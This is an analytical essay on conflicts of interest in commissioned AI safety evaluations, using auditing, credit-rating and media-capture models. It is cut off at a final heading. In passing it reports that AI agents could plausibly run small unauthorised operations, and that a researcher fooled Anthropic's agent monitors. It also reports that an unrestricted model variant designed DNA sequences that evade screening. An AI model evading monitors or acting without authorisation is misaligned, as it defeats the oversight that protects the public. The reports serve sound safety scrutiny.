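# Independence and bias in safety evaluations commissioned by frontier AI developers

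## Who commissions safety evaluations and what independence means

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well the protections around it hold. An evaluator may test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, whether it could break into a computer network unaided, or whether it deceives the people supervising it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what restrictions. Customers, governments and the public mostly see the results in a system card, the report that a developer often publishes with a new model.

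Developers run some safety evaluations themselves and bring in outside organisations for others. An outside evaluation is commissioned when the developer requests it and supports it with money, computing credits or special access. A commissioned evaluator has a conflict of interest because the company it examines will decide whether to invite it again. This creates a risk of distorted reports, but judging whether a particular report is distorted requires separate evidence.

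### Four ways a model comes to be tested

In-house tests can have large consequences. OpenAI concluded from its own assessment that its flagship model GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in the company's safety framework, and it tightened security around the model as a result. The finding was a burden for OpenAI, though it also drew attention to the model's power. Outsiders have few ways to check such a result or learn about tests that the developer ran but didn't report.

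Government bodies also test models before release. The American and British institutes, CAISI and AISI, do so on a voluntary basis, as Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, points out. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the US government to evaluate frontier models for cyber capabilities before release, with developers granting up to 30 days of early access. Developers can still influence what becomes known even when governments are involved. In February 2025 the American institute authorised Scale AI, a company that mainly provides AI training data, to test models on its behalf. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, companies that used the service could choose whether to share their results with the institutes.

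Researchers can study publicly available models without a developer's invitation or permission. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which examines how far AI might speed up AI research. They work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR also does commissioned work, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations and marks those done in partnership with a developer. The distinction between commissioned and uninvited work is less clear than that label suggests, because METR runs its evaluations and research partly on free tokens (units of model use) from the companies.

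| Route | Who sets the question | What the tester can see | Who pays | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Developer | Whatever the developer holds | Developer | Developer |
| Commissioned | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | What the developer grants | Developer, the evaluator's donors, or both | Evaluator, developer, or both |
| Government | Agency, sometimes with a contractor | What the developer grants, mostly voluntarily | Mostly taxpayers | Agency or developer |
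| Uninvited | Researcher | Public products and documents | The researcher's funders, sometimes with free credits from developers | Researcher |

### One commissioned evaluation from request to release

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant evaluators deep access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluations. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological capabilities, has published its general terms, so its June 2026 pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good case to follow.

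A developer influences an evaluation before testing begins by deciding whether to invite an evaluator, which one to invite, and which area of risk to have them assess. The industry's own account of good practice leaves these decisions with the company. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes developers engaging outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

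Developers can also influence an evaluation through the access and time they give the evaluator. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes testing several checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, and a "railfree" variant that lacks the trained tendency to refuse. On a task that asks the model to design genetic sequences that slip past DNA suppliers' screening tools, the launch candidate refused, while the railfree variant set a new high score. An outsider with the public product would have seen only the refusal. SecureBio still had to rely on OpenAI's word that the checkpoint it reported results for was representative of the launch version. For the later Astra model, OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing and SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio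 cut the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio helped write, 20 business days or more are often necessary.

SecureBio asks some for-profit clients to cover the costs of an assessment and takes no payment from others. It discloses which clients pay, and it refuses funding that depends on the result. This removes the most direct financial pressure, payment for a favorable result, but the hope of being hired again could still influence an assessment.

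SecureBio ran the tests by its own methods, though OpenAI suggested ways to elicit the model's full capabilities. Such suggestions can make a test more accurate, because poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, but they also give the developer some influence over the method. To guard against developers training their models to pass its tests, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and reports only summary scores.

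The developer reads SecureBio's draft before publication and may point out confidential business information for removal, but SecureBio's terms give it no authority to remove unfavourable findings. Developers have a larger role at this stage when other evaluators review a document instead of a model. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions about the risk report. The document can also change during the review. METR (2026) reviewed an 11 February version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version of 3 March, and committed to publishing again if the public version differed from the revision in ways that affected its opinions.

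SecureBio publishes its own account alongside the developer's, so readers can compare the two. Its summary for GPT-5.6 Sol includes at least one figure unfavorable to OpenAI. In a test of safeguards after the limited release, the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%. The developer controls its own system card, and NPR found that system cards can give little detail on how evaluators reached their results.

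OpenAI alone made the final decision on release. SecureBio could inform that decision but had no power to block it. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law yet required developers to submit to third-party evaluation.

### Four kinds of independence

Evaluators and developers both use the word "independent" loosely, and it can mean several things. An evaluator is financially independent if its income does not depend on the developer. It is organisationally independent if the developer has no say in its management or staffing, and no other business with it that a bad report might harm. It has independence of method if it can choose the tests and interpret the results, and independence in publication if it can publish unwelcome findings without the developer's consent.

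An evaluator can have some of these and lack others. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. But METR acknowledged in a disclosure quoted by NPR that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Anthropic announced in September 2026 that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. By contrast with METR's funding, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and another part of Accenture already has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other firms. Accenture therefore has far better access than an uninvited researcher but much weaker financial independence.

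Independence of method also matters less for some kinds of work than for others. Buck, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes assessors who generate facts by running tests from those who analyse evidence that comes mostly from the developer. An evaluator with its own test suite can contradict the developer's numbers. A reviewer of the developer's report can find bad reasoning and ask for more information, but will have trouble noticing a result that the developer never wrote down. Buck also distinguishes between reports that draw conclusions from facts they state and reports that give a public verdict based on private evidence. The second kind protects trade secrets, but readers must take more on trust, so the evaluator's independence matters more.

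### Bias, noise and what a reader should believe

Two honest evaluations of the same model will rarely give the same score because of random variation, or noise. Bias is error that is consistently in one direction. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 60% of some large class of hazardous tasks, and the new model's true rate is 62%. If an honest evaluator draws 100 tasks at random, the standard error of the score is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. In roughly 30 of every 100 such evaluations, the score will fall below 60% by chance and the model won't receive the safeguards. With 2,500 tasks, the standard error shrinks to about one point and the chance of that mistake drops to about 2%.

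If something in the procedure takes five points off every score, the evaluator wrongly clears the model about 70% of the time with 100 tasks and more than 99% of the time with 2,500. Adding tasks of the same kind reduces random error but not bias, so a biased evaluator reaches the wrong conclusion more consistently.

The missing five points can arise without dishonesty. Four days of access may be too few to find the prompts that bring out a model's best work, or the developer may withhold a tool that real users will have. They may also come from shading, where an evaluator tries to please a client by marking borderline successes as failures. Outsiders can't tell from the score which of the three caused the gap.

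Noise in real evaluations can be much larger than in this example. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for setting an upper limit. An interval that wide would hide an error of a few hours in the developer's favour.

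An evaluator can make two kinds of mistake. One is false reassurance, where the evaluator judges a dangerous model safe and the harm falls largely on the public. The other is a false alarm, where the evaluator judges a safe model dangerous and much of the harm falls on the developer through delay and lost sales. How much a reader should trust a report depends on how often the evaluator makes each mistake and on what the reader believed beforehand.

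In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous, so a reader starts with a 20% estimate that any one model is dangerous. An honest but noisy evaluator raises the alarm on 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, giving 160 true alarms and 80 false ones. It clears the other 760 models, 40 of which are dangerous. A clean report should therefore lower the reader's estimate from 20% to about 5%, and an alarm should raise it to about 67%.

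Suppose the evaluator now secretly reports half of its alarms as clean. It clears 880 models, 120 of them dangerous, so a cleared model has about a 14% chance of being dangerous. Only the clean reports become less reliable. An alarm still means a 67% chance of danger, because true and false alarms have fallen in the same proportion. Readers who know how often the evaluator suppresses alarms can correct for it, though they still learn less than they would from honest reports. Those who assume the evaluator is honest will put a cleared model's risk at 5% instead of 14%. If the evaluator suppressed every alarm, a clean report would carry no information, and readers should keep their initial estimate of 20%.

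### The size of the market

Andrew Freedman of the policy nonprofit Fathom told NPR that he estimates the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Evaluators rely on some mix of cash from developers, free credits and access, philanthropy, private investment and government contracts.

Paid evaluation is easiest to see in performance testing, a field related to safety evaluation. LMArena (2026), which ranks models by users' preferences, sells evaluations to AI developers and other firms. Its measure of annualised revenue passed $30 million in December 2025, less than four months after it launched the product. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Evaluators that concentrate on safety are mostly nonprofits. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose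 AI*, judged many assessors small enough to be vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they assess.

METR has since become much richer without taking developers' money. On 14 August 2026, it reported on its *Updates* page that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. In October 2026, CNBC compared that figure with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported to the US tax authority for all of 2024. This fivefold difference probably overstates METR's growth, because donors may pay out commitments over several years, whereas the contributions are a single year's receipts. METR's money comes from foundations, individuals, pooled funds, the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. Some donors may themselves have ties to developers.

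Staff are now in short supply as well as money. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers. Even a well-funded evaluator can still lose its access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the question "Is my business going to dry up?" when he spoke to CNBC about what happens to an auditor after an unfavourable report.

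### Why commission at all

The case for commissioning evaluations rests on access that uninvited outsiders cannot get. The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses of outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's own work, for instance by repeating a test in which a model fell just short of a danger threshold. They can try different methods on the same question, including attempts to break the safeguards. They can also supply skills or staff that the developer lacks, such as a virologist. This matters most in specialised or classified fields and just before a launch, when the developer cannot wait for a public agency to build the expertise.

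Confidential access is the strongest of these reasons, and METR's record supports it. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits the breadth and depth of this access for letting METR conclude, without the caveats earlier projects had needed, that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. As part of the work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled some of the systems that monitor its agents. Testing the public product could not have revealed these weaknesses, and Anthropic had no obligation to allow the exercise. OpenAI has since allowed a similar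 one.

These arguments justify inviting skilled outsiders in and showing them a great deal. They give much less support to letting the developer choose the evaluator, the date and the depth of the evaluation, which the Forum treats as part of the same package. AI companies stand to gain most from advanced models, so there is a fair argument that they should bear most of the cost of evaluation, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* But a company can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Where it does both, Thurnherr and colleagues warn, an evaluator that needs continuous demand from the companies it tests has a reason to produce favourable assessments.

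## When fees and repeat business outweigh reputation

An evaluator that hopes for repeat business can gain by shading its report in the developer's favour. It can also lose a great deal if someone finds out. Shading pays when

G > p × L

where G is the extra business that a favourable report brings, p is the chance that someone exposes the shading, and L is the reputation and future income that the evaluator would then lose.

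Suppose an evaluator hopes for $3 million of future work from a developer (these figures are invented). It has a 90% chance of getting the work after a favourable report and a 50% chance after an unfavourable one. G, the expected gain from a favourable report, is therefore 40% of $3 million, or $1.2 million. If exposure would cost the evaluator $8 million, shading the report pays whenever p, the probability of exposure, is below 1.2/8, or 15%.

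G depends on the difference the report makes, not on the size of the fee. If the developer committed to the $3 million whatever the result, G would be zero. If the evaluator thought an unfavourable report would cut its chances to 10%, G would double to $2.4 million and shading would pay at any p below 30%. This can happen without a threat from the developer, because the evaluator acts on its own guess about how the developer will react.

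Shading three borderline results in the developer's favor is much harder to expose than fabricating a clean report, particularly when honest scores are noisy. The inequality therefore gives more reason to worry about small distortions in ambiguous results than about outright fabrication.

### One client among many

Economists worked out most of this reasoning for auditors and credit rating agencies, which have long charged the companies they assess. In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) considered an auditor that has several clients, where outsiders read the accounts but can't observe how good the audit was. She defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounts and reports it. An auditor that lacks independence fails at the reporting stage. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, compares DeAngelo's definition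 with later ones.

DeAngelo assumes that an auditor earns more from an existing client than it needs to make the work worthwhile, because the auditor already knows the client's books and the client would face costs in changing firms. The auditor loses this surplus if the client leaves, so the client has some power over the auditor. But if the auditor bends its report for one client and outsiders find out, it may lose the surplus from all its other clients too. A large audit firm with many clients has more to lose in this way, so DeAngelo concludes that, other things being equal, it will be more independent than a small firm with few.

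Suppose, as an extreme case, that an evaluator has ten equally valuable clients, that an unfavourable report is certain to lose the client concerned, and that exposure would lose all ten. G is then the value of one client and L the value of ten, so shading is profitable only if p is below 10%. With two clients, the threshold rises to 50%. If the clients differ in size, the threshold is the share of the evaluator's future income that comes from the client being evaluated. An evaluator that relies on one developer for 60% of that income would therefore gain by shading for that developer unless the chance of exposure was above 60%.

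Some evidence contradicts this prediction. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two studies that found auditors report more conservatively when a client is large relative to the local office that handles it. This may be because a large client's collapse attracts more attention and bigger lawsuits, so p and L rise along with G. Fear of lawsuits is a real part of L for American auditors. As Rothenberg notes, some other countries have almost no such liability, and there reputation may be an auditor's main reason to do good work. The same may be true of an AI evaluator that nobody can sue.

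### Why a good reputation may not be enough

Rating agencies have often told critics that lax ratings would ruin the agencies themselves. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests this argument in a model where an agency rates products repeatedly and investors revise their opinion of its honesty. The agency earns income both from complex products, such as securities built out of many mortgages, and from other sources. In the model, concern for reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from the other sources. When complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings.

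The most trusted agency is the one that cheats partly because its reputation can survive a failure. Suppose that top-rated products fail 2% of the time if the agency is honest and 10% of the time if it inflates its ratings. Investors who were 99% sure of the agency's honesty will still be about 95% sure after one failure, since products rated honestly sometimes fail too. Investors who were only 50% sure will drop to about 17%. The trusted agency therefore loses much less from a single bad rating, and its approval is worth more to the companies that pay for it.

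Outside income helps keep an AI evaluator independent only if the evaluator would lose that income if its bias were exposed, and if the income doesn't come from the same developer. Accenture has a very large business outside AI evaluation, so it has a lot to lose from a scandal. But some of that business is promoting Anthropic's tools, so Anthropic can offer or withdraw more than the evaluation contract.

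### Readers who take reports at face value

Mathis and colleagues consider only one agency. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models competition between agencies, mostly treating the cost of a lost reputation as a fixed amount to keep the problem manageable. In the model, issuers want to sell investments to investors, and one or two agencies rate the investments. Half the investments are good and never default, and the rest sometimes do. An agency gets private but imperfect evidence about whether an investment is good. It shows the issuer a proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. No issuer wants to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only from good ones. Real agencies have worked in much the same way. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, describe one fee for the assessment and a further fee for publishing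 it.

Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives and discount its ratings accordingly, and trusting ones, who take every rating at face value. If a highly rated investment defaults, everyone learns whether the agency lied, and a dishonest agency loses its future profits. The agency inflates its ratings when the fee exceeds the expected cost to its reputation. This is the same inequality as before, with the fee as G and the chance that an overrated investment defaults as p.

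The fee in turn depends on how many investors are trusting. Suppose there are 100 investors, each of whom would buy one unit of an unrated investment for $6, so the issuer can raise $600 without a rating. A trusting investor who sees a good rating will buy two units at $5 each. Sophisticated investors won't buy at that price, because they know that a good rating is uninformative if the agency gives one to everything. If 70 of the investors are trusting, the rated issue raises $700 and the issuer will pay up to $100 for the rating. If 90 are trusting, it raises $900 and the issuer will pay up to $300. An agency with an expected reputation cost of $200 will tell the truth in the first market and inflate its rating in the second.

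Some readers of AI evaluations are surely trusting in this sense. A customer who sees in a system card that outsiders tested the model may not ask how long they had or who chose them. Discounting clean reports from dependent evaluators corrects a reader's own beliefs. If every reader did this, developers would also have little reason to reward leniency, and G would shrink.

Bolton and colleagues also found that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings for issuers who matter more to them because they have larger issues or return often. Inflation is also more likely in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose inflated ratings. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, likewise argue that the value of a reputation depends on fees, default rates, competition for analysts and expectations about the future.

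In a two-period extension of their model, Bolton and colleagues treat the reputation cost as lost future fees. An agency that inflates a rating earns a fee today but loses an equal fee later if investors catch it, which happens with probability p. Honesty is more profitable only if the future matters to the agency more than 1/p times as much as the present, or more than five times as much if p is 20%. An evaluator that expects its field to grow quickly might meet that condition, but one that may run out of money in six months probably won't.

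### The race towards lenient evaluators

Competition could in principle make evaluators more honest, since a developer that wants a convincing report can go to the most credible one. But it can also favour lenient evaluators, even when none of them softens its findings. Suppose there are two honest evaluators, a strict one that flags 30% of the models it tests and a lenient one that flags 10%. Each developer stays with its evaluator after a clean report and switches to the other after a flag. In the long run, the lenient evaluator will have three-quarters of the market. If the strict one then relaxes its standards to win clients back, no strict evaluator will remain.

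Bolton and colleagues find more mixed effects from competition. With two agencies, each can charge less for a good rating because a second one adds less than the first, so each gains less from inflating. But each probably also has less future profit to protect by staying honest. The clearer harm comes from issuers who collect two ratings and publish only the better one. If each agency is right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 20% chance of getting a good rating from one honest agency and a 36% chance of getting at least one from two. The market is therefore worse off with two honest agencies than with one, but still better off than with a single agency that inflates, which is worse than having no ratings at all.

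Evaluators with few clients have a stronger incentive to be lenient. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, showed that rating agencies in a market with few issuers may inflate ratings to build a double reputation, for credibility among investors and for leniency among issuers. Bolton and colleagues cite a finding by the American securities regulator that 12 firms arranged 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in its sample. Frontier AI evaluators have even fewer important clients. A developer can also more easily notice leniency, because it can compare the evaluator's report with its own test results. The public usually lacks such results, so an evaluator can become known as lenient among developers well before anyone else suspects it.

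*Contagious Deregulation*, a study of government grants, suggests that such competition happens in practice. It reports that auditors who lost clients when smaller grants no longer required an audit went on to issue fewer negative audits of larger grants. Some people in the AI field expect similar trouble. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, recommend standard terms of engagement to stop developers shopping for favourable auditors.

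Other economists think reputation works better than this. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, argue that it can keep ratings sound even when issuers pay for them, although issuers will still hide the ratings they dislike. They blame bad ratings more on the regulators who relied on them. Jeon and Lovo explain that when investors buy ratings for their accuracy, an agency that loses their trust loses its business. But if banks or pension funds need a rating to satisfy a rule, the agency can keep selling it after everyone has stopped believing it. Jeon and Lovo report evidence for and against a race to the bottom, and think both accounts of the industry contain some truth. A law that required AI developers to get a clean report from any approved evaluator could create the same problem, unless evaluators with poor records lost their approval.

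The effect of competition also depends on whether assessors can publish without being asked. In Wang and Xu's model in *Race to the Top* (2015), competition increases rating inflation when agencies publish only the ratings that issuers request, but reduces it when agencies can publish unsolicited ratings. Unsolicited tests of released AI models could have a similar effect, but only on claims that outsiders can check using the public product.

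A shortage of skilled staff is probably slowing the race at the moment. An evaluator with more requests than it can handle can replace a lost contract fairly easily, but not access to a developer's unreleased models, which only that developer can provide.

### Evaluators whose main asset is credibility

The auditors and agencies in these models seek profit, which comes from their clients. METR doesn't fit because it takes no money from developers, and SecureBio fits only partly, since some of its clients pay nothing. For such evaluators, G consists largely of access to unreleased models, confidential information and free computing.

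DeAngelo's point about few clients therefore applies to access as well as to fees. Four developers took part in METR's first Frontier Risk Report. If access to each were equally valuable, and exposure would end all four relationships, METR would gain by shading whenever p, the chance of exposure, was below 25%. This probably overstates the temptation. If a developer shut out an evaluator after a harsh but accurate report, donors might give the evaluator more support, which would offset part of the loss. Exposure also might not end all four relationships, since a developer that wanted a lenient evaluator would have no reason to leave.

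L is probably large for a well-funded nonprofit. Donors, governments and prospective staff support it because they believe its findings, and it could lose most of that support if one lie were exposed. Donations that depend on credibility and don't come from developers also meet the condition in Mathis and colleagues' model that enough income should come from elsewhere. A small evaluator that will close without its next contract has little future left to lose, whether or not it is a nonprofit. If L in the first example were $2 million instead of $8 million, shading would pay at any p below 60%.

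Bolton and colleagues assume that a default reveals with certainty whether the agency lied, which they admit is somewhat extreme. This is the assumption that transfers worst to AI, because AI evaluations have no equivalent of a default. A dangerous model that an evaluator wrongly clears may do no visible harm for years, or nobody may trace the harm back to the model. Even if someone does, the evaluator can say that it made an honest mistake with noisy data. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. A second evaluator, a former employee or tests after release could still expose a false report. But if the probability of exposure, p, is only 2%, a potential loss of $8 million deters an evaluator no more than a certain loss of $160,000 would.

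Many people who work at safety nonprofits took the job because they worry about AI, and most would hate to mislead the public even if nobody ever found out. If c is the dollar value of that discomfort, the evaluator benefits from shading only when G is greater than p × L + c. In the first example, with p at 5%, the expected loss from exposure is $0.4 million and the gain is $1.2 million, so the evaluator will stay honest if its staff would need more than $0.8 million to make up for their discomfort. But the same commitment to safety can also increase G. Someone who believes that their presence inside a developer makes a catastrophe less likely may value continued access far more than any fee, and may soften a report to keep it.

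Caring about reputation can also distort reports. Mariano, in *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry*, modelled rating agencies that want to look accurate and found that a monopoly agency may ignore its own evidence and follow public information. An evaluator that depends on its credibility has the most to lose from being wrong alone. It may play down a worrying result that it can't fully explain if most experts think a new model is harmless, and be just as reluctant to publish a reassuring result if they expect the model to be dangerous.

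## Media-capture models and what they predict for evaluators

A favourable report from one evaluator is worth little to a developer if another evaluator publishes the damaging result. To hide a finding, a developer may therefore have to win over everyone who knows about it. Economists have studied this problem for governments that want to keep scandals out of the news. Even where the law forbids censorship, a government can reward newspapers and broadcasters for staying quiet, for instance with a policy that helps their owners' other businesses. In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, Besley and Prat (2006) worked out when a government can afford to capture the media in this way.

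### The price of silence

In Besley and Prat's model, the incumbent politician is either good or bad, and voters can't yet tell which. If the incumbent is good, the n news outlets find nothing. If the incumbent is bad, there is a probability q that they all obtain proof of it. The incumbent knows what they have found and privately offers each outlet a payment for silence. Outlets that accept the payment report nothing, and the rest publish the story. Voters then choose between the incumbent and a challenger they know nothing about.

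Outlets earn money from readers, who want news. An outlet that publishes the story alone earns a, and if m outlets publish it, each earns a/m. The incumbent gains r by staying in office. The cost of making payments is represented by τ (tau), so a payment that costs the incumbent t is worth t/τ to the outlet. If τ is 2, half the value is lost, perhaps because the incumbent has to disguise the payment as a subsidy.

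A single published story informs every voter, so the incumbent must buy all the outlets or none. It might seem enough to compensate each one for its share of the readers, a/n. But an outlet that expects the others to stay silent knows that it could refuse, have the story to itself and earn a. Each outlet therefore demands a, which costs the incumbent τa. Capture is affordable when

n × τ × a ≤ r

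If the two sides are equal, the incumbent only breaks even. Besley and Prat (2005) note in an earlier draft of *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* that the incumbent may or may not pay in that case.

Voters in the model understand all this and draw conclusions from silence. Suppose 80% of incumbents are good and q is 70%. If the outlets are free, silence raises the voters' estimate that the incumbent is good from 80% to 93%. Voters remove 14% of incumbents, and about 91% of politicians in the next term are good. If the incumbent can capture the outlets, voters learn nothing from silence, they remove nobody, and the proportion of good politicians stays at 80%.

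Voters can't solve this by removing every incumbent who gets no bad press. If they did, a bad incumbent would have no reason to pay for silence, and the outlets would publish whatever they found. Silence would then be evidence that an incumbent was good, so voters would want to keep the incumbents they had promised to remove.

The real-world evidence fits the model but is weak. In Besley and Prat's sample of 88 countries, chief executives had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state held a large share of the newspaper market and 5.2 years elsewhere. Corruption was also higher where the state's share was large. Countries with concentrated newspaper ownership differed from other countries in similar ways. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and don't claim that it shows cause and effect. The effect could run the other way, because a ruler who has been in power for a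 long time may have had more opportunity to take over newspapers.

Peru under Alberto Fujimori offers more direct evidence of what it costs to silence the media, because his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept detailed records of his bribes. McMillan and Zoido, whose research Besley and Prat cite, found that he paid the media about a hundred times as much as judges and politicians. They took this as a sign that the media were the strongest check on the government.

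### What silence would cost a developer

Applying this condition to AI evaluators is an analogy, since Besley and Prat wrote about politicians and the press. The developer corresponds to the incumbent, and r is what it gains if a damaging finding stays hidden. The evaluators correspond to the outlets, and a is what an evaluator gains in reputation, donations or new work if it alone publishes the finding.

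Suppose r is $100 million, a is $5 million and τ is 2 (these figures are invented). Silencing one evaluator costs the developer $10 million, so it can silence up to ten.

| Evaluators with the finding | τ | Cost of silencing them all | Worth $100 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | $40 million | Yes |
| 10 | 2 | $100 million | Breaks even |
| 11 | 2 | $110 million | No |
| 4 | 6 | $120 million | No |
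| 4 | 0.5 | $10 million | Yes |

Rules that make it harder to reward evaluators can work as well as having more evaluators. If such rules raise τ from 2 to 6, the developer can no longer afford to silence even four evaluators. But τ depends on the kind of reward. METR's refusal of money from AI companies makes τ very high for cash but doesn't change it for free computing, which METR accepts.

Free computing may even have a τ below 1, which Besley and Prat's definition allows. If a developer has spare capacity, it might give an evaluator $1 million worth of model use that costs $500,000 to supply. At that rate, the developer in the example could afford to silence 40 evaluators.

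Besley and Prat expect τ to depend on who owns an outlet. A broadcaster that belongs to a larger group is easier to influence, because the government can help one of the group's other businesses. Until 2003, the FIAT group controlled two of Italy's three main national newspapers, and it stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports, subsidies for new cars and spending on roads, all of which Italy had at various times after the war. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools gives Anthropic a similar way to reward a lenient assessment.

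The size of *a* for evaluators is uncertain. A newspaper that suppresses a scandal loses readers to papers that print it. An evaluator's donors and clients may never learn that it had anything to publish, and publishing may make other developers less willing to invite it. But an evaluator that exposes a serious danger may attract donations and staff, and people who joined it to prevent catastrophes will value publication for its own sake. If *a* were only $1 million, silencing four evaluators would cost $8 million instead of $40 million.

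What an evaluator earns by publishing alone also depends on how widely people read its work. In an extension to the Besley and Prat draft, some readers will follow a story to any outlet, while others read only their usual one. Suppose four evaluators each have a quarter of the audience, and half of all readers read only their usual source. An evaluator that publishes alone then reaches 62.5% of the audience and earns about $3.1 million, so silencing all four costs $25 million. The developer may not need to silence all four if it can tolerate some readers knowing the findings.

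The condition doesn't depend on q, the quality of the tests. With a higher q, evaluators find more problems, but the developer can still buy their silence at the same price. Better tests help the public only if evaluators are free to publish the results.

A ban on letting developers see draft reports might not help much either. In the model, the incumbent makes offers after learning what the outlets have found, but Besley and Prat point out that it could just as well make them in advance. If q is 70%, an evaluator would accept a certain $3.5 million instead of a 70% chance of $5 million. A developer that rewards its evaluators throughout the year could get the same silence without asking to see a draft.

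### Paying with access

Governments that can't easily pay newspapers can still offer them exclusive interviews. Besley and Prat cite a claim by Robert Reich, a cabinet member in the previous administration, that George W. Bush's White House gave access and scoops to friendly reporters and denied them to unfriendly ones. In their model, the government gives up nothing by granting interviews, but each interview is worth less to an outlet when more outlets get one. The government can silence the media if an interview is worth more to each outlet, even when every outlet gets one, than breaking a damaging story alone.

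The developer's gain, r, no longer appears in this condition. Because the developer spends nothing to give access, it will use access to hide even a minor embarrassment. The number of evaluators still matters. If access is worth $12 million in total and evaluators share that value equally, two evaluators get $6 million each and stay silent rather than earn $5 million each by publishing. Three evaluators get only $4 million each, so they publish.

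This protection is weaker for AI evaluators because access may not lose much value when others have it too. An exclusive interview is valuable largely because it is exclusive, but an evaluator needs access to study unreleased AI models whether or not other organisations have it. If access is worth $6 million to each evaluator regardless of how many get it, no number of evaluators is enough to prevent capture.

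### Numbers and silence as evidence

Besley and Prat show that capture can itself increase the number of outlets, so a field with many evaluators is not necessarily safe from capture. In another extension of their model, outlets decide whether to enter the market at a fixed cost. Suppose q is 70% and setting up an evaluator costs $500,000. A free market supports seven evaluators, because their total expected income from publishing is $3.5 million, enough to cover seven such costs. But the developer in the example can afford to silence up to ten. Each new evaluator can therefore expect a payment as large as the income it would earn if it alone published the finding, and as many as ten will enter. If the entry cost falls to $250,000, the free market supports 14 evaluators, which is more than the developer can afford to silence, so they all publish.

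Besley and Prat also let outlets choose how much to invest in investigation. If a scandal is easy to find, many outlets find it, and the story comes out because the incumbent can't afford to silence them all. If only a few of the best outlets find it, the incumbent pays them to keep quiet, and the hope of such payments encourages them to investigate more. The best-equipped evaluators are therefore the most valuable to capture, and the technical quality of their work doesn't show that they are independent.

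With τ at 6, the developer in the example could silence three evaluators but not four. A dangerous ability that anyone can demonstrate with a public chatbot would soon become known. A weakness that appears only in internal systems, which two or three evaluators have examined, would be much easier to hide.

A long run of reassuring reports is also ambiguous. Besley and Prat consider incumbents who choose how much to steal, knowing that larger thefts are easier to detect. Stricter scrutiny makes a theft of any given size more likely to be caught, but also leads incumbents to steal less. A country without scandals may therefore have either a very independent press or a very obedient one. Similarly, clean reports could mean that developers fear their evaluators and take great care, or that evaluators no longer publish what they find.

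### Where evaluators differ from newspapers

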